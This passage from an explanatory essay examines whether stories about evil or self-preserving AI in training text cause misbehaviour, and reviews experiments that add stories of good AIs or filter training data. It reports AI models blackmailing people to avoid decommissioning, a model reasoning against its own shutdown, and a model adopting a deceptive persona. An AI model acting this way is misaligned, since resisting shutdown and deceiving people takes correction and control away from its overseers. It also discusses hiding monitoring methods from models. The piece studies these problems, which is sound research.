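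In its public statements, Anthropic gives the stories a larger role. The Next Web (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Anthropic, calls HAL 9000 and the Terminator "concerning baggage" for an AI.

The research better supports the claim that safety training had a gap than the claim that fiction contributed to the threats. Kutasov and colleagues changed Claude's training after pretraining, and its behavior improved. They did not test whether removing science fiction from the pretraining data would stop the threats.

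The third step of the paperclip argument offers a rival explanation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) applies it to tests like this one, as does a science fiction writer in a comment under Transformer's article. In one transcript Anthropic published, a model whose goal is to serve American interests reasons that its decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". The transcript cannot show whether the model worked this out or had read it somewhere.

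A model could learn about self-preservation from almost any adventure story, even one that isn't about AI. Turner's essay cites a study that identified the training passages that most influenced a model's stated wish to keep running. The most influential was a script featuring HAL. In the discussion below the essay, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second most influential was about a man dying of thirst who comes face to face with a snake.

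### Stories written for machines

If models can learn to misbehave from bad examples, they might also learn to behave well from good ones. Aaron Silverbook, who runs the project Hyperstition AI, has had AI systems write 5,000 novels for this purpose. The novels retell old plots with a kind machine added. For example, Huckleberry Finn gets a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act". Silverbook also planned stories about a benevolent, angel-like helper named with a newly invented symbol, so that no earlier text could have portrayed it badly. He didn't really expect this to work, but it was cheap to try.

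Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story, and both did much worse than the documents about AIs resisting temptation. The second kind helped somewhat when the researchers told the model to act as the helper. They suggest the stories did worse because most of a novel is plot and scenery, and because a small model may not generalise from a pleasant companion on a raft to a decision about shutdown. The documents about resisting temptation also had an advantage, because they covered the same situations as many of the test questions.

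Anthropic had more success with fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to documents about the constitution cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about undramatic events such as a difficult conversation.

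These stories narrate the AI character's inner monologue and show it setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm, because Anthropic wants the model to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. A human reader would probably take the character to be conscious. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological detail matters, and say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work just as well.

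A small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma was more efficient than their fiction, reducing misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, training on good examples doesn't make a model immune to misalignment. When Tice and colleagues further trained their models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of what text about AI they had been trained on before.

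### Filtering, labelling and warning

A company could leave the frightening stories out of its training text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even with the frightening text still there. The filter was also crude, and removed a news item about a public discussion of military ethics that mentioned a robot that looks for land mines. A model that has never read about an AI facing temptation may also be poorly prepared for it. The good examples often describe the AI considering the bad action and then rejecting it.

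Transformer describes a compromise in which companies keep the stories but label them as bad examples during training. It also reports a better argument for filtering, from Alek Westover of Redwood Research, who would remove descriptions of the methods researchers use to catch misbehaving models. A model would then have to work out for itself how to evade those methods, and might make mistakes.

None of these measures requires writers to stop writing about misaligned AI. Kokotajlo asked Turner to say clearly that people should go on discussing how AI might go wrong. Turner added a note saying that the problem should be addressed in training, and that self-censorship would have too little effect to matter among trillions of tokens. The amount of text used by Tice and colleagues supports him. A 30,000-word story is about 40,000 tokens, so it would take nearly 140,000 such stories to match the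 bad examples they added throughout training, and 12,500 to match the smaller set they added at the end.

People copy, summarize and argue about popular stories, which multiplies them. A single source can also affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on transcripts the company had released from its own research. Anthropic had to do extra work to remove the behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that models may behave worse once they begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because what people have written about such AIs is much bleaker.

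Another commenter on Turner's essay, Martin Randall, asked when the warnings could have been a mistake. If ordinary human writing never makes a model misaligned, the warnings were harmless. If it can, people needed the warnings to know to choose training text carefully. Silence would have been better only if human writing would be safe without the stories about bad AIs, and such stories already existed by 1968, when *2001* came out. This argument is persuasive about the genre as a whole, but it doesn't excuse a company that knows about the effect and does nothing.

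### Does the kind of story matter?

None of these experiments separates awakening stories from goal-pursuit stories. The filter used by Tice and colleagues removed any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, as well as any that mentioned OpenAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its short list of suspicious nouns included both "goals" and "consciousness". Anthropic's statements refer to science fiction in general.

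Both awakening stories and goal-pursuit stories give reason for worry. Marks and colleagues warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting its treatment and then sabotage its developer in apparent revenge, whether or not the Assistant "really is" conscious. A system that felt nothing could therefore act out an awakening story. Claude's paperclips already came from goal-pursuit stories, and the more careful of these stories describe how an AI might hide its intentions and corrupt its successor. A scenario that helps people understand the danger more accurately may also be easier for a model to act out.

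A direct comparison would be cheap. Researchers could train one copy of a model on awakening stories and another on goal-pursuit stories, matched like the two versions of the port story, and compare how the copies behave when someone tries to switch them off. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens of new documents, enough for two sets of the size they added at the end. At their prices, training on each set would cost less than $100. They have released their models, but fiction had so little effect on models of that size that a larger one would give a fairer test.
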